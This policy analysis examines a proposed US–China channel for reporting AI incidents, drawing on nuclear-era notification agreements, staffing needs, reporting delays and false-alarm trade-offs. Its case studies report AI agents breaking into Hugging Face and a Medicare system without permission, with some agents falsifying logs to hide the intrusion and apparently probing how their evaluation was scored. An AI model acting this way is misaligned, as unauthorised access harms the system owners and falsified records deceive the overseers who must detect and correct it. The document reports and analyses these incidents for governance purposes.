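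They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly or falls into the wrong hands, endangering life or property badly enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. A gradual decline in a model's performance would not qualify. Paul Triolo, a technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent accessing websites or other online resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

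The incidents at Hugging Face and Medicare show how much these triggers differ. Nearly 700 agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and tried to hide this by falsifying logs. The Medicare incident involved a single agent, which did little damage. In the table, each target is hypothetically in China.

| Trigger | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gains unauthorised access (Triolo) | Yes | Yes |
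| Danger needing an urgent, large-scale response (Elmgren and Koh) | Arguable | No |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Probably not | No |

A high threshold for reporting incidents spares officials from handling trivial notices. It would also leave out small intrusions of unknown origin, which a government may well mistake for the start of an attack. The two countries could use a low threshold for brief written notices and a high one for waking officials. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would have incidents that affect nuclear command systems reported quickly to both leaders, and few other events would need that.

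Elmgren and Koh's exclusion of hostile acts is hard to apply at the start of an exchange, because neither side may know yet whether an act was hostile. It would work better as a reason to end an exchange than as a condition for starting one.

### What the nuclear agreements required

Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, recommends two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union as models, the 1963 agreement that created the Washington–Moscow hotline and the September 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. Another precedent is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which states adopted five months after the Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government had said nothing publicly about the explosion until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station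 had detected the radiation.

| | 1971 agreement | 1986 convention |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | United States and Soviet Union | Any state, with the International Atomic Energy Agency |
| What triggers a notice | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation and a risk of war; unidentified objects on missile warning systems | A release of radiation that may cross a border and matter for safety there |
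| What the state must send | Immediate notice, using the hotline if urgent | What happened, when and where, followed by updates |
| What happens next | The weapon's owner tries to make it harmless | The state answers requests for more information |

Both agreements are binding, unlike the proposed AI channel, but much of their content would suit a voluntary arrangement. The 1971 text covers unexplained incidents, so a government can send a notice before it knows the cause. The 1986 convention allows early information to be incomplete and calls for updates as the state learns more.

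A first notice about a stray AI agent could follow the same pattern. It might include the time an American agent entered a Chinese server, the internet addresses it used, whether the developer had stopped it, and a promise of an update in six hours. The model's name and the cause of the incident could come later. A Chinese engineer could check the time and addresses against the server's records.

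The 1971 agreement also required each country to warn the other of missile launches that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction. Ruhl suggests an equivalent for AI, with each country announcing major training runs or new military systems that use AI. Countries would have to disclose much more than they would in accident notices, because they would be telling a rival about work that is going well.

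### Who answers, and what they may reveal

In January 1995, a Norwegian research rocket looked enough like an American missile on Russian radar that officers alerted President Boris Yeltsin. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews. Similarly, a notice about an AI agent could reach a foreign ministry but not the engineers defending a network, leaving them to prepare for an attack.

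Elmgren and Koh want technical staff closely involved in running the incident channel. The State Department could run it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main point of contact with frontier AI developers. The Chinese foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI, or let that agency lead. Triolo also expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, either in existing safety institutes or in new bodies.

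An incident channel would need staff around the clock. In winter Beijing is 13 hours ahead of Washington, so nine-to-five offices in the two capitals are never open at the same time. Keeping one person at a desk day and night takes 168 hours of work a week, which requires at least five full-time staff, allowing for holidays.

Existing lines are a poor substitute. Elmgren and Koh say that the defence ministries' telephone link requires 48 hours' notice for a call, and Beijing has left American calls unanswered in a crisis. Ruhl gives a more encouraging example from 2020, when the Chinese military feared a surprise American attack and Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly used the link to reassure his counterpart. Even with a civilian channel, the two countries would still need the military one for some accidents. If an American drone swarm malfunctioned in the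 South China Sea, for instance, a Chinese commander would probably want to hear from an American officer.

Triolo says the channel's durability will depend on how it protects sensitive information. Since 2021 China has required technology companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and American analysts believe that Chinese intelligence services benefit from these reports. American agencies also keep some software flaws secret for their own use. Each government therefore has reason to expect that the other's spies will read what it sends. The two sides could leave unrepaired flaws out of first notices and agree not to publish each other's messages without permission. The 1986 convention similarly lets a state provide information in confidence.

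Elmgren and Koh want the channel to impose no enforceable duties. The two governments could still agree on what normally follows a notice. For example, the recipient might acknowledge it within an hour, the sender might have the developer shut the agent down and preserve its records, and both might hold a technical call the same day. Without a routine like this, officials receiving a notice would have to invent a response while deciding whether their country was under attack.

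### Nine days and eighty-four days

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, its agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Before then, nobody in Washington could have told Beijing that the agents were OpenAI's, even with a reliable incident channel. In the Medicare case, OpenAI notified the Australian government 84 days after the breach.

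The next table adds the 48 hours that the defence link requires, again as if the targets had been Chinese. The real delays would have been longer, because the table leaves out any time OpenAI would have taken to tell Washington and any time officials would have needed to decide.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Incident begins | 11 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI identifies its agents, or tells the government concerned | 20 July | 10 September |
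| Delay with an instant channel | 9 days | 84 days |
| Delay with the 48-hour defence link | 11 days | 86 days |
| Share of the delay that the instant channel removes | 18% | 2% |

The two governments can alert each other only as quickly as companies report incidents to them. In May, Bessent said that the leading American companies' cooperation with the government had all been voluntary. A California law passed in 2025 requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, but to a state office, not the federal government. China is stricter about cyberattacks, and since November 2025 has required network operators to report serious ones within one to four hours. But those rules mainly cover the owners of networks that are attacked, and may not cover a developer whose agent breaks into someone else's network.

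Triolo thinks both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Elmgren and Koh agree that incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would start on the channel now because AI is advancing quickly and mature reporting systems could take too long to develop. An October article in China Daily (2024) also raised the problem, urging the two governments to discuss setting up departments to detect AI risks and accidents.

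Requiring American developers to search their records within 24 hours of a request through the channel could save time when nobody yet knows who is responsible. If the victim in the Hugging Face case had been Chinese and Beijing had asked on 16 July whether the agents were American, this rule could have given it an answer on 17 July, three days sooner. The rule would not have helped in the Medicare case, because Australia's systems missed the breach and its government had no reason to ask. Only OpenAI could have shortened that delay. A deadline that ran from discovery would not shorten the time a company takes to discover a breach, so developers would also have to monitor their agents well enough to notice when one strays.

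### False alarms, blame and silence

A company that must report within hours will sometimes be wrong. Let *p* be the chance that a suspected accident is real, *B* the benefit of an early warning if it is, and *C* the cost of a warning that turns out to be false. Sending the warning makes sense when

*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

If the benefit of warning about a real accident is 9 and the harm from a false alarm is 1, officials should send a notice once there is a 10 per cent chance that the accident is real. If a false alarm would embarrass the minister and raise the harm to 9, they should wait until the chance is 50 per cent. The two governments can therefore get earlier warnings by making false alarms less harmful, for example by marking first notices as provisional and agreeing that a withdrawn notice needs no apology. But too many false notices would also be harmful, because the recipients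 might stop reading them.

Fear of blame is a stronger reason to stay quiet. By sending a notice, Washington would admit to Beijing that an American company had lost control of its product, and Beijing could use the admission in propaganda or to demand compensation. But late disclosure can do more damage than the accident itself, as the Australian ministers' anger showed. Suppose the embarrassment of a prompt notice does a government 2 units of harm, and being caught hiding an accident does 10. Hiding is then worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below 20 per cent. The chance may well be that low when the victim's own systems miss the intrusion.

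Even a legal duty to report does not guarantee that a government will report an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium-106. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia runs the Mayak nuclear complex. Russia belongs to the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, but it denied that there had been an accident at Mayak, and no government acknowledged being the source. Other countries can at least measure radiation that drifts across their borders, but they may be unable to detect an AI accident that stays inside one company's data centre.

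A government could also misuse the channel by attacking its rival and calling the attack an accident. The timing of the notice helps distinguish a real accident from a disguised attack. An attacker has little reason to reveal an intrusion the victim has not found, so a notice that arrives before the victim detects anything is fairly believable, while a later one looks more like an excuse. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, an American explanation on 20 July would have come four days after the victim disclosed the attack, and the falsified logs would have made it harder to believe.

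METR, an American organisation that tests AI agents, investigated and reported in August that the agents' behaviour seemed mainly aimed at finding out how their evaluation was being scored. That explanation might have sounded strange, and a Chinese investigator would need to see some of the agents' records before accepting it.

A channel could even make an honest delay in reporting an accident more dangerous. Suppose a Chinese ministry finds an intrusion from American servers and at first considers an accident and an attack equally likely. If it believes that Washington reports 80 per cent of accidents within three days, and three days pass without a notice, it should put the chance of an accident at 17 per cent. But Washington might not know about the accident yet, as it would not have known in July. If the ministry understood that Washington reports only 5 per cent of accidents that quickly,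 it would still put the chance of an accident at 49 per cent after three days of silence.

This is a good reason to want domestic reporting first, as Triolo does. Washington and Beijing could also reduce the danger without waiting for new laws. When they open the channel, they could tell each other how long their companies usually take to discover and report an accident.
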